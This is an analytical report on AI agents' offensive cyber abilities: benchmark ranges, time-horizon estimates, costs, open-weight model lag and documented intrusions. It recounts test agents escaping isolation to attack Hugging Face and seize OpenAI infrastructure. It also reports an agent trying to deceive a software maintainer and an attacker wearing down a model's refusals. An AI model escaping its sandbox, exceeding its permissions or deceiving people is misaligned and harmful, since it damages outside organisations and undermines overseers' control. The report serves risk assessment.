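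The timing also stopped once the agents had one piece of evidence that they controlled the research network. They did not have to find the valuable research, copy it off the network or shut anything down. A thief with similar control of a bank's network would still have to reach the payment systems.

### A second set of ranges

All the results so far come from one institute, and the Zero Energy results cover only one company's models. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence from Fudan University in China. It introduces eight ranges, containing 156 machines in total, which other researchers can download and use. Only 43 of the machines are part of a route through the network. The other 113 are there to waste the attacker's time, as most machines in a real organisation would.

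The agent receives the address of an entry point and must first break in there. It then tries to take over as much of the network as possible within two hours and 500 steps. Some of the ranges include antivirus software, and some have a second AI agent that acts as a defender and responds to suspicious activity.

GPT-5.5 had the highest average success rate of the six models, at 31.7%. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 15.0%, after Liu and colleagues excluded 12 attempts that it had refused to continue for safety reasons. The other four scored between 5.7% and 13.0%. These rates measure how much of the networks the agents compromised, so they are not comparable with the number of complete takeovers on The Last Ones. GPT-5.5's attempts lasted 85 minutes on average, but that average includes failed attempts, and no attempt could last longer than two hours, so it doesn't measure how long GPT-5.5 takes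 to compromise a network.

Repeating an attempt often changed the outcome. GPT-5.5's score rose from 31.7% to 43.9% when Liu and colleagues counted a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. In one attempt, it tried a ready-made exploit on a vulnerable server and failed, but in another it wrote its own exploit and took over the server. Results also varied widely between simulated networks. The best agents compromised almost everything in some networks but never got past the entry point in others.

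Many of the failures came from poor decisions about where to look. The agents spent much of their effort on machines with no usable weakness. In one range, they broke into a staff wiki but did not search it thoroughly for the passwords that would have taken them further. An agent designed for security testing failed at the same task. Giving GPT-5.5 a map of the network and details of the weaknesses raised its average only to 46.3%, so it had trouble carrying out the whole attack even with that information.

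Liu and colleagues also tested a stage that The Last Ones omits and that the router error partly removed from Zero Energy. They gave the agents the addresses of 15 web applications containing 110 vulnerabilities and asked them to find as many as they could. GPT-5.5 found 16.1% of them per attempt on average and spent about 28 minutes on each application. Its success rate fell from 35% for vulnerabilities it could reach in two actions from the front page to 11% for those that took six.

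An intruder does not need to find every vulnerability, however. Over three attempts, GPT-5.5 found at least one vulnerability in 12 of the 15 applications. Some of these would expose information without giving control of the server, so GPT-5.5 could not necessarily have broken into 12 organisations. But the result suggests that a model can score a low percentage on this kind of test and still pose a substantial risk. GPT-5.5 found 31 vulnerabilities in total, but only 17 of them in more than one attempt, so luck also played a part.

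These scores are out of date as a measure of the best models, because GPT-5.5 is older than GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed on Zero Energy. The ranges also don't include the kind of Windows network that Zero Energy simulates, so neither test can replace the other. Results still seem to vary between runs, but while older models varied in whether they succeeded, the newest models on Zero Energy vary mainly in how long they take. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time, but its median run took almost three times as long as its fastest.

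Variation between attempts helps an attacker less in a monitored network than in a laboratory, where an agent can fail twice and succeed on the third attempt, having only used more tokens, because in a monitored network the first failure may alert the defenders. The agents that Liu and colleagues tested repeatedly connected to decoy services and left warnings in the logs, so a real security operations center might have stopped some of them before they could try again.

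### What an attack run costs

In April 2026 one could still reasonably argue that a human expert was cheaper and more reliable than an AI agent. Mythos Preview had failed at The Last Ones in seven of ten attempts, so an attacker could expect to pay for more than three attempts per success. An expert who needed 20 hours would cost $2,000 at an assumed $100 an hour. An expert who always succeeded would therefore be cheaper if each agent attempt cost more than $600.

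It is unclear whether an attempt cost that much. At the price per token implied by GPT-6.2 Astra's Zero Energy runs, 100 million tokens would cost about $230, but Mythos Preview may have cost much more per token. The argument about reliability was stronger, especially for an attack on a real network, where defenders might have noticed each failure.

The December results undermine both parts of the argument, at least for a network like Zero Energy. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 would pay for less than two hours of the same expert's time. Nobody has shown that a person could compromise Zero Energy that quickly, and AISI estimates that an expert would need ten times as long for The Last Ones, which is much easier. The agent also succeeded in every run, so an attacker would not have to pay for failed attempts.

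Both Astra models cost about $10 per hour, and GPT-6.2 Astra was cheaper mainly because it finished sooner. The figures use OpenAI's public prices, according to Diario TI. They exclude the cost of preparing the attack and of obtaining network access and a model without safeguards. Someone using an open-weight model would have to buy or rent hardware, which could cost more or less than OpenAI charges.

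Using more tokens can also improve the result, since Mythos Preview was still making progress on The Last Ones when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens. Drew Breunig concluded from this in April that to secure a system, its owner has to use more tokens on finding exploits than attackers will (reported in Willison, 2026). The owner has some advantages, such as permission to test the network and knowledge of how it works. At $168 a run, a bank could afford to repeat the test after every important change to its systems.

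The difference between $168 and $2,000 hardly matters to someone trying to steal $81 million from one bank, as in the Bangladesh case, but it matters more to someone with many targets. One median-priced run against each of 1,000 organisations would cost $168,000. If a person needed 20 hours for each network, the same campaign would take 20,000 hours of skilled work, or about ten years for one full-time expert.

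## How quickly is this ability growing, and who can get it?

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, never solved Zero Energy, but its GPT-6 Astra, released that September, solved it reliably. Results like these show that models are improving but not how fast, because they record only whether a model reached the target. Researchers measure the rate with time horizons, which put models of very different strength on one scale.

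### How researchers estimate a time horizon

The method comes from METR, a US non-profit that tests AI models. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled professionals on most of about 170 tasks and then ran each AI agent about eight times on every task. Agents succeed less often as tasks get longer, and METR describes the decline with a curve:

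p = σ((log h − log t) · β)

Here p is the probability that a particular agent completes a particular task, and t is the task's expert time. METR calculates t as the geometric mean of the successful human attempts, which keeps one very slow attempt from dominating the average. The agent's 50% time horizon is h, and β describes how steeply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The researchers know t for each task and choose the h and β that best fit the agent's successes and failures.

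Suppose an agent has an h of one hour and a β of 1, using natural logarithms. On a one-hour task the two logarithms cancel out, so its success rate is σ(0), or 50%. It would succeed 80% of the time on a 15-minute task and 20% of the time on a four-hour task. Its 80% time horizon is therefore 15 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizons of the models they tested were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β between about 0.8 and 1. A headline that gives a horizon without its success rate could therefore be wrong by a factor of four to six.

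The result also depends on whose time the researchers measure. When METR compared people fixing problems in its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. An error in these human times tends to raise or lower all models' horizons together, so Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the rate of growth than in any single model's horizon.

A longer horizon means that the agent can complete harder tasks, though people often misread it as meaning that the agent works faster. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, point out that the method ignores how long the AI takes. If a model's horizon doubles from eight hours to 16, an eight-hour task may take it as long as before. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) notes that a horizon is also not the time an agent can work unattended.

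How much faster a model works than a human expert varies widely by task. Digital Today reports that GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes and 22 seconds to solve one of AISI's reverse-engineering tasks, which involve working out how a program functions without its source code. AISI thought an expert might need about 12 hours, so the model was roughly 70 times as fast. The advantage seems much smaller on The Last Ones, which would take an expert about 20 hours. No model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens, and that many tokens would last about six hours at the speed of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy.

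### AISI's doubling times

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that the best models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, measured at an 80% success rate on models released since late 2024. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI said it could not tell whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

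The 4.7-month doubling time comes from only a few models, but it stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when AISI left out each model in turn. Estimates based on other tasks are similar. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm that worked with ten professional security experts, found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. AISI calculates 4.2 months from METR's data on software tasks.

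Estimates of the horizons themselves agree much less. An independent estimate from June 2025, in *extending cyber task horizons* (2025), gave the best models of the time a 50% horizon of six minutes and a doubling time of about five months. AISI estimated an 80% horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released three months later. Using METR's ratio between 50% and 80% horizons, its 50% horizon would be between one hour and about an hour and a half. Three months of growth at either group's rate would not produce a tenfold increase, so most of the difference must come from which tasks each group chose and how it timed them.

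AISI's horizons are also low because it deliberately limits each model to 2.5 million tokens per task. The cap makes old and new models comparable, and without it the newest ones succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in mid-2026, found that a task that takes an expert ten times as long needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens. A fixed budget therefore runs out first on the longest tasks, where some failures show only that the agent ran out of tokens.

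Raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the 80% horizon at the frontier from about two hours to about 14 hours. It also made the trend for the past year's models about 60% steeper, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. If the same correction applied to the 4.7-month estimate, the doubling time would be about three months. This figure is rough because the two estimates cover different sets of models.

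Even with the cap, the suite of tasks has become too easy. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. AISI reports that Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt within 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and completed the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the cap. To find the task length at which success falls to 80%, researchers need tasks long enough for the model to start failing. If a model never fails on the longest tasks, researchers can't tell from this suite whether its horizon is 15 hours or 150.

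The two-hour figure for the capped frontier also looks low, because Mythos Preview has a perfect record on tasks at least four times as long. AISI obtained that figure with a version of the curve-fitting method that discourages extreme estimates, which may explain part of the discrepancy. The 14-hour figure could be too high, because it is longer than any task in the suite.

AISI's list of publications up to late October 2026 contains no newer doubling time for cyber tasks, and the more recent evidence comes from its harder ranges. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that progress in 2026 was faster than AISI expected, even though AISI kept raising its forecasts. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* quotes AISI as seeing "currently no evidence" that the acceleration will slow.

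### Why a forecast for 2028 would have been wrong

A simple forecast from the February trend, in which horizons double every 4.7 months, is that a model would complete a 20-hour task in early 2028. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes. Twenty hours is 75 times as long, so reaching it would take about 6.2 doublings, or 29 months.

Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in April 2026, about 23 months before the forecast date. This gap is mostly because the forecast and the result measure different things. Uncertainty in the February trend doesn't explain it, since doubling times of 4.1 and 5.0 months give dates between late 2027 and spring 2028.

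| | Forecast | Result in April 2026 | Effect at 4.7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 80% | 30% (three of ten attempts) | 15 to 20 months earlier |
| Token budget | 2.5 million | up to 100 million | about 13 months earlier |
| Type of task | self-contained exercises | a 32-step attack on a network | unknown, probably later |

Under METR's formula, with a slope (β) between 0.8 and 1, the task length at which an agent succeeds 30% of the time is roughly 9 to 18 times its 80% horizon, a difference of between three and four doublings. This slope comes from METR's software tasks, and the slope for cyber tasks may be different.

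The table's figure for the token budget comes from AISI, which found an increase from two hours to 14 when it raised the limit to 50 million tokens. That sevenfold increase is 2.8 doublings. The budget matters especially here because an agent limited to 2.5 million tokens would have had no realistic chance of finishing The Last Ones, however capable it was.

Together, these two effects account for 28 to 33 months, more than the 23 that need explaining. If that total were right, a model would have finished The Last Ones around the release of Sonnet 4.5, but even Opus 4.6 never did in AISI's tests in early 2026. Part of the excess comes from double-counting some of the improvement, because an agent with more tokens also succeeds more reliably. Older models also gained less from a larger budget than the sevenfold increase seen in frontier models.

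The rest probably comes from the type of task. Kwa and colleagues found that models do worse on "messier" tasks of the same length, such as those where the agent gets little feedback, and an attack across a network is messier than a self-contained exercise. AISI's 14-hour horizon supports this explanation. On METR's curve, an agent that completes 14-hour tasks 80% of the time should complete a 20-hour task about 75% of the time. The first version of Mythos Preview completed the range in three of ten attempts, and the second in six of ten. Ten attempts are too few to be sure, but the range does seem harder for an AI than expected for a 20-hour task.

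Some of the gap also reflects faster progress. Mythos Preview beat the trend on AISI's own measure, with the same cap and 80% threshold, so a change in test conditions can't be the whole explanation. Later results strengthen the case. At 4.7 months per doubling, the success rate on a task should take 15 to 20 months to rise from 30% to 80%, but GPT-6 Astra came out five months after Mythos Preview's first success and completed a much harder network in all 11 runs.

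Nguyen and Fithian give another reason to distrust a straight line on this kind of chart. They reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI models and found that tasks of between two and 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for an AI. Moving from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. If cyber tasks follow the same pattern, a forecast that starts at 16 minutes starts where progress is easier and should be too optimistic about later progress, although the forecast for The Last Ones was too pessimistic.

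For a bank, the date when AI agents first succeed occasionally matters at least as much as the date when they succeed reliably, because a criminal with hundreds of possible targets can make money with an agent that succeeds three times in ten. A spy who wants one ministry's correspondence has fewer chances, so they would need an agent closer to the 80% standard and might have to wait for a better model.

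### Who can use the strongest models?

All these measurements describe what a model can do when testers have full access to it. An attacker needs access too, and developers limit it, for example by withholding a model from general release, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, or by vetting individual users. OpenAI released GPT-5.5-Cyber as a limited preview open only to security professionals, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*. Programmes like this let defenders do work that looks the same as an attack, such as building an exploit to check whether a vulnerability is serious.

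A developer can also release a model to everyone with safeguards on. Diario TI reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November 2026, days after AISI tested it on Zero Energy. In a passage Mathur quotes, AISI says the barriers between its results and a real attack include the public version's safeguards and monitoring, the need to gain initial access, and the need to avoid or outpace a security team.

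Safeguards are imperfect, and most criminal use of AI that researchers have documented so far involved closed models, according to *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI.

A restricted release delays attackers only until someone else offers a similar model on easier terms. With Mythos Preview, this happened within the same month. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and AISI describes it as the second model to complete one of its simulated network attacks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that by the summer, four publicly released closed models had completed The Last Ones, the best of them in seven of ten attempts. (CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is AISI's American counterpart.) The testers had switched off the models' safeguards, so an attacker would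 still have needed a way past those, but no longer needed Anthropic's approval to use a model this capable.

American companies' access restrictions don't bind developers in other countries. China's 360 Digital Security Group has reported significant progress with its own system for finding vulnerabilities, according to a guest commentary for RUSI. The commentary argues that systems like Mythos Preview are likely to spread, so containing one model won't contain the ability. A government that can train its own models doesn't need to get past OpenAI's filters. Western access rules may therefore delay foreign spies much less than they delay ordinary criminals.

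### How far behind are open-weight models?

Most criminals cannot train a frontier model, but they can download an open-weight one, which its developer can neither monitor nor recall. The developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests, but AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* warns that people who download it can often undo that training easily.

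AISI measures the delay by matching each open-weight model to an older closed model with similar scores and counting the months between their releases. It published its estimate in July 2026, after testing two leading Chinese models.

| Open-weight model | On self-contained cyber tasks | On The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | level with Claude Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | level with Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly 7 months earlier |
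| DeepSeek V4-Pro | level with Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | below Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |

AISI concludes from these comparisons that leading open-weight models trail the frontier by four to seven months on cyber tasks. In its internal tests of models from most of 2025, the delay was six to ten months. AISI regards the range results as weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than self-contained tasks. But the ranges are the more relevant test for whole intrusions, and there the delay is at the longer end. AISI may also have slightly underestimated the open models, because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them.

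The same delay in months can mean very different gaps in ability, depending on how quickly horizons double. If they double every 4.7 months, a model four to seven months behind the frontier can complete tasks between a third and just over half as long as the frontier model can. If they double every three months, as they may with larger token budgets, that model can complete tasks only a fifth to two-fifths as long. Open-weight models could therefore stay the same number of months behind while falling further behind in the length of attack they can complete.

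The estimate also predates any evidence on whether open-weight models would repeat the jump in April. GLM-5.2 matched models from before Mythos Preview, and AISI cautions that this doesn't predict whether later open models will make the same jump. The best evidence so far comes from tests of Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. UK AISI and CAISI tested it in July 2026, shortly before Moonshot published the model's parameters, and it finished The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack or trying to develop exploits.

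Kimi K3 was only about three months behind Mythos Preview if a single success counts. The gap is longer when measured by average attempts. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, about the same as Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released five months earlier. The strongest American models averaged 28.5 steps by then.

Kimi K3 was further behind at building exploits. It reached the top tier on none of ExploitBench's 41 Chrome vulnerabilities, while the leading models reached it on 20 on average. A criminal with Kimi K3 would therefore be better equipped to move through a weakly defended network than to build a new way into a well-maintained one. A criminal with stolen credentials might not need an exploit to get in.

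Cost is unlikely to stop criminals from using these models. At advertised prices, AISI estimates that a full 100-million-token run on a range costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 with either of the Claude models they matched. An attacker who wanted to avoid leaving records with an outside company would have to run the model on private hardware, which costs more upfront.

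If AISI's delay applies to GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September 2026, an open-weight model could match it between January and April 2027. The earlier part of that range looks too early, because the delay on The Last Ones was about seven months and Zero Energy is a harder test of the same kind. The NCSC's Peter Haigh expects open-weight models to gain the ability seen on Zero Energy during 2027, according to Diario TI. The delay could be longer if a developer decides not to publish a model that strong.

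## How long have real intrusions involving AI taken?

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected the first large case of spies using AI agents on real networks. This was about seven months before Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated network, The Last Ones. Since then, security companies have described criminal campaigns involving AI in Mexico and Brazil. In 2026, agents under test also broke into real organisations, or tried to, without anyone asking them to.

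These intrusions involve conditions that the cyber ranges lack, such as working staff, old equipment and people who may respond to an alert, but they are poorer evidence about time. Testers can record when an agent starts, while investigators have to reconstruct the start of a real intrusion from whatever logs survive. Most published accounts give the dates of a whole campaign but not the hours spent on any single target.

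### GTG-1002

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign by a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 and considers Chinese and state-sponsored. The group used Claude against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, chemical manufacturers, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. It lists technology companies and government agencies among the organisations breached, but no financial institution.

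People chose the targets and approved the move from reconnaissance to exploitation, the use of stolen credentials inside a network, and the final choice of what to take. Claude worked on several targets at once and, by Anthropic's estimate, did 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

Anthropic gives times for two examples. In the first, Claude spent one to four hours surveying a target, finding a vulnerability, building an exploit, getting in and looking around, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the work. In the second, Claude spent two to six hours copying a database and sorting its contents by intelligence value, while the operator spent five to twenty minutes.

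Together, the two add up to three to ten hours of AI work from first look to stolen data, but a whole intrusion would take longer. The examples may come from different victims, and Anthropic gives no time for the lateral movement in between, which is mainly what cyber ranges like The Last Ones test. The human minutes also include only time spent working. If Claude finished a stage at midnight and its operator read the results at 9 a.m., neither the AI hours nor the human minutes would include the nine-hour wait. Some of Claude's sessions spanned several days.

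Claude's mistakes also slowed the group down. It claimed to have credentials that didn't work and presented public information as a discovery, so people had to check what it reported. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Anthropic was describing a 2025 model, and the obstacle has probably shrunk, since GPT-6.2 Astra took over Zero Energy in all 12 runs with nobody checking its work.

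Anthropic gives no start date for the campaign. The ten days it reports are the length of its investigation, not of the attack. They came after Anthropic detected the campaign, and it was still finding and banning the group's accounts during that time.

### Nine Mexican agencies

Each account of the best-known criminal case gives a different duration. In February 2026, Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reported that, according to the Israeli company Gambit Security, an attacker had used Claude against the Mexican government for "roughly a month", starting in December. Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT to Steal 195 Million Mexican Government* (2026) reports that by April Gambit had traced the activity from late December to mid-February, about seven weeks. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions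 of Mexican government* gives two and a half months, which would be right only if the campaign began at the start of December.

The end date is uncertain too. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, links Gambit's findings to activity as late as June 2026. Mid-February may therefore be when Gambit's evidence stops, and the attack may have continued afterwards. The accounts also disagree about how many people were responsible. Expert Insights describes one person, while Live Science describes a small group.

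The accounts agree that the attacker got into nine government bodies and took about 150 gigabytes of data, including records on 195 million taxpayers, voter records and government employees' credentials.

*Vibe Hacking*, by the security company Trend Micro, gives more useful dates. The company found an attacker's conversations with an AI agent on a server the attacker had left exposed. According to these conversations, the attacker compromised six Mexican government bodies between 27 December 2025 and 4 January 2026. Government offices probably had fewer people monitoring their systems during those nine days, as Bangladesh Bank did on the weekend of its theft.

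The conversations are evidence that one attacker with an AI agent could compromise several government bodies in little more than a week. Six bodies in nine days averages a day and a half each, and nine agencies in seven weeks averages about five and a half days each, but neither average is the time one agency took. The attacker could have worked on several at once, may have studied some of them before 27 December, and may have spent most of the seven weeks copying data from networks broken into in the first few days.

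That week included a lot of human work. Trend Micro found that the attacker used the agent mainly as an assistant, watched it, and interrupted it when it went in the wrong direction. Claude also refused many requests when the attacker identified the target as a government body, and the attacker had to try repeatedly before it cooperated. An agent that needed neither correction nor persuasion would have been quicker. The biggest speedup Trend Micro describes was in reading source code, settings and logs, which the agent could search almost immediately for passwords and mistakes that a person would once have had to find by hand.

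Some of the attacks failed. Trend Micro saw cases in which the agent could not move beyond its first foothold because the victim had configured its systems well. An attack on a municipal water utility serving the Monterrey area failed at a later stage. Cybersecurity Help's *Hackers target Mexican water utility in AI-driven campaign* reports that the attacker entered the utility's office network in January, then tried and failed to reach the systems that run the water supply. A bank would be in a similar position if an attacker breached its office network but not its payment systems.

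Four security companies have written about this attacker. They agree on what the attacker did, but they are not four independent sources on when it happened. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* explains that Gambit asked Dragos, which specialises in industrial systems, to help analyse the water utility intrusion. Trend Micro identified its attacker as the same one partly by matching details with the earlier reports.

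### Hugging Face

The real intrusion with the best-documented timing was an accident. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym with their safeguards off, in an environment meant to isolate them from the internet. The models found a way out and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, because they inferred that it might hold solutions to the test. An unreleased research model carried out most of the intrusion, with some help from GPT-5.6 Sol.

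OpenAI says the agents gained access to the public internet on 8 July. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the earliest action that Hugging Face could recover was at 02:28 UTC on 9 July, and 93 minutes later the agents were running commands with full rights on an outside machine. On 10 July one agent found credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed online. On 11 July the agents ran their first commands on one of the company's production servers.

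Around midnight they had administrator-level access to view a whole cluster, a group of machines that software manages as one. Early on Sunday they could make changes in other clusters and had started copying private data. OpenAI says they took under 13 hours to get from the first server to administrative access across several clusters. Hugging Face cut them off on Monday 13 July.

The company later reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions. Its account, which skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, puts the time inside its infrastructure at "roughly two and a half days". The recovered actions span about four and a half days, from 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July, and average one every 22 seconds. The intrusion therefore lasted 13 hours, two and a half days or four and a half days, depending on what is measured.

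13 hours is the right figure to compare with the ranges, because it measures the time between initial access and control. It is slightly less than GPT-6.2 Astra's median of 15.4 hours on Zero Energy. This is surprising, because GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy and OpenAI describes the research model as comparable to Sol in scale. The intrusion also fills a gap in the range's results, because Hugging Face relies heavily on cloud services and Zero Energy has none.

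The number of agents probably explains part of the speed. METR, which reviewed the incident with Redwood Research, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and files on a board they had set up, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They shared credentials and tools, and OpenAI found that they had developed a way to settle conflicts between their actions. The Zero Energy tests left open whether several agents on one network would help or hinder each other, but at Hugging Face they helped. An attacker who could afford only a few agents might have needed longer.

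The agents took much less than they could have. They ran code on 41 production servers, gained full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). But the only customer content they opened was five datasets that seemed related to the test, according to the account in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. A thief with the same access would have gone after everything of value. The 13 hours would have been enough to reach it, though copying it out would have taken longer.

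Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, through monitoring that uses AI to sort alerts, and also used AI to analyse the attack. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. If that is right, it detected the agents within hours of their entry on the Saturday, but they still had time to spread. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, lists improvements, including that a serious alert now reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

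OpenAI took longer to notice what its agents were doing, even on its own systems. On 26 June, agents gained administrator rights over an internal service that supplies software to test machines. An alert the next day led staff to the test responsible, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents kept their access for nine days, until 5 July, when OpenAI investigated a crash of the service, found an administrator account that should not have existed, and took the service offline.

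The tests resumed on 7 July, and the attack on Hugging Face followed. On 19 July, agents used a recently disclosed vulnerability to gain higher privileges on one machine in a cluster in OpenAI's research environment, then took over the cluster. This time OpenAI responded within a day. By early on 20 July it was removing 22 administrator accounts that the models had created, and later that day it found the link to Hugging Face.

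### Other tests that reached real systems

Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have since said their models hacked real systems during testing. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) attributes Anthropic's cases to misconfigured tests, the earliest in April. Anthropic disclosed them on 30 July, so the public may have learned of the first breach about three months or more after it happened. No account gives the duration of any of these intrusions.

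UK AISI's incident followed in the same month, during a test on two cyber ranges where the institute had left internet access open so that agents could download tools. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations between 25 and 28 July. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive the volunteer who maintained it, but the volunteer refused the code.

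AISI has found no resulting harm, so the incident gives a time for detection but not for a break-in. The activity went on for up to three days before the institute's general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and had stopped every run within an hour. Attempts to deceive people can move only as fast as those people respond, and here one of them stopped the attack by reading carefully. AISI says the agent nearly succeeded in several cases.

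### The Department for Work and Pensions

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays pensions and benefits to millions of people, detected a cyber incident on the night of Thursday 26 November 2026. On Saturday it confirmed that the incident was deliberate, calling it "an attempt to gain unauthorized access", according to The Korea Times' *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by cyberattack* (2026). The department had taken a range of services offline as a precaution, and several were still down that day. Payments continued, and the department had no evidence that anyone had taken personal data.

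The claim that AI was involved rests on a statement by the prime minister, Andy Burnham, who told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that AI tools appeared to have enabled the attack. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears as Andy Burnham Calls* reports that the government has not identified the tools or methods, and that its assessment is not a completed forensic finding.

The NCSC has reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, some of which compromised systems or caused downtime. It says the attacks had become faster, cheaper and more persistent, but the weaknesses were not new and the tools gave attackers no new abilities. Burnham's claim fits that pattern, but people without AI could have attacked the same weaknesses. It is not known when the attack began, how far it got or whether the attacker gained initial access, so the case does not yet help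 estimate how long such an intrusion takes.

### Has an AI agent broken into a bank?

In the closest published case, Trend Micro found that a second group, probably Portuguese-speaking and separate from the Mexican attacker, had been using an AI agent against Brazilian financial organisations since April 2026. The agent explored the internal networks, gave administrator rights to accounts the attackers controlled, and copied data out of databases. The group therefore reached two of the larger end points, control of an office network and access to systems that hold records.

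Trend Micro doesn't name the organisations or say whether any of the "financial organisations" is a bank. It could not identify the model, and it doesn't say how long any stage took. The evidence that an agent did the work is also indirect. Trend Micro inferred the agent's role in Brazil from scripts that contained descriptions of the agent's own reasoning, whereas in Mexico it could read the attacker's conversations.

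Two other reports mention financial institutions, but neither clearly shows a break-in at a bank. GTG-1002 targeted financial institutions, but Anthropic doesn't report that it broke into any. ThaiCERT's *Hackers Used Claude Code to Develop Attack Tools, Stealing 150GB of Data* (2026), a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team, counted at least ten Mexican victims in early March, one of them a financial institution. Later reports count nine government bodies. The financial institution may have been the tenth victim, left out because it wasn't a government agency, or Gambit may have dropped it after further analysis.

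Neither Trend Micro nor Anthropic describes an agent that reached a payment system or moved money. The only full timeline for a bank theft is still the Bangladesh case, in which people did all the work.

### The cases side by side

| Target | Start and end | Elapsed time | What the AI did | What people did | Defences | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 30 organisations (GTG-1002) | Start unknown; detected mid-September 2025 | 1–4 and 2–6 hours for two example stages; **per target unknown** | 80–90% of tactical work | Chose targets, approved key steps | Unknown; most targets have no confirmed breach | Anthropic's monitoring of its users |
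| Nine Mexican government agencies | Late December 2025 to mid-February 2026, perhaps later | About seven weeks in all; six bodies within nine days; **per target unknown** | Wrote scripts, searched networks, copied data | Supervised and corrected the agent | Uneven; some well-configured targets held | The attacker left a server exposed |
| Brazilian financial organisations | From April 2026; end unknown | **Unknown** | Explored networks, gained administrator rights, copied data | Operated the agent; extent unknown | Vulnerable internet-facing servers | Trend Micro's investigation |
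| Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July 2026 | Under 13 hours from first server to control; two and a half days inside | The whole intrusion | Set the test, did not direct the attack | AI-assisted monitoring, slow weekend response | Its own monitoring |
| OpenAI's internal software service | 26 June to 5 July 2026 | Nine days until removal; **time to gain control unknown** | The whole intrusion | Set the test, let it continue after an alert | Monitoring, but shared credentials | A crash of the service |
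| Three organisations in Anthropic's tests | From April 2026; disclosed 30 July | **Unknown** | Breached the organisations | Misconfigured the tests | Unknown | Anthropic's disclosure |
| Outsiders in UK AISI's test | 25 to 28 July 2026 | No break-in reported; up to three days until the alert | 19 unsanctioned actions | Set the test, left internet access open | A maintainer refused the code | AISI's general monitoring |
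| DWP | Start unknown; detected 26 November 2026 | **Unknown** | Unknown; the prime minister says AI tools appeared to have enabled the attack | Unknown | Unknown | Detected on a Thursday night; details undisclosed |

Only at Hugging Face does anyone know how long the agents needed to get from entry to control.

### Which intrusions become public

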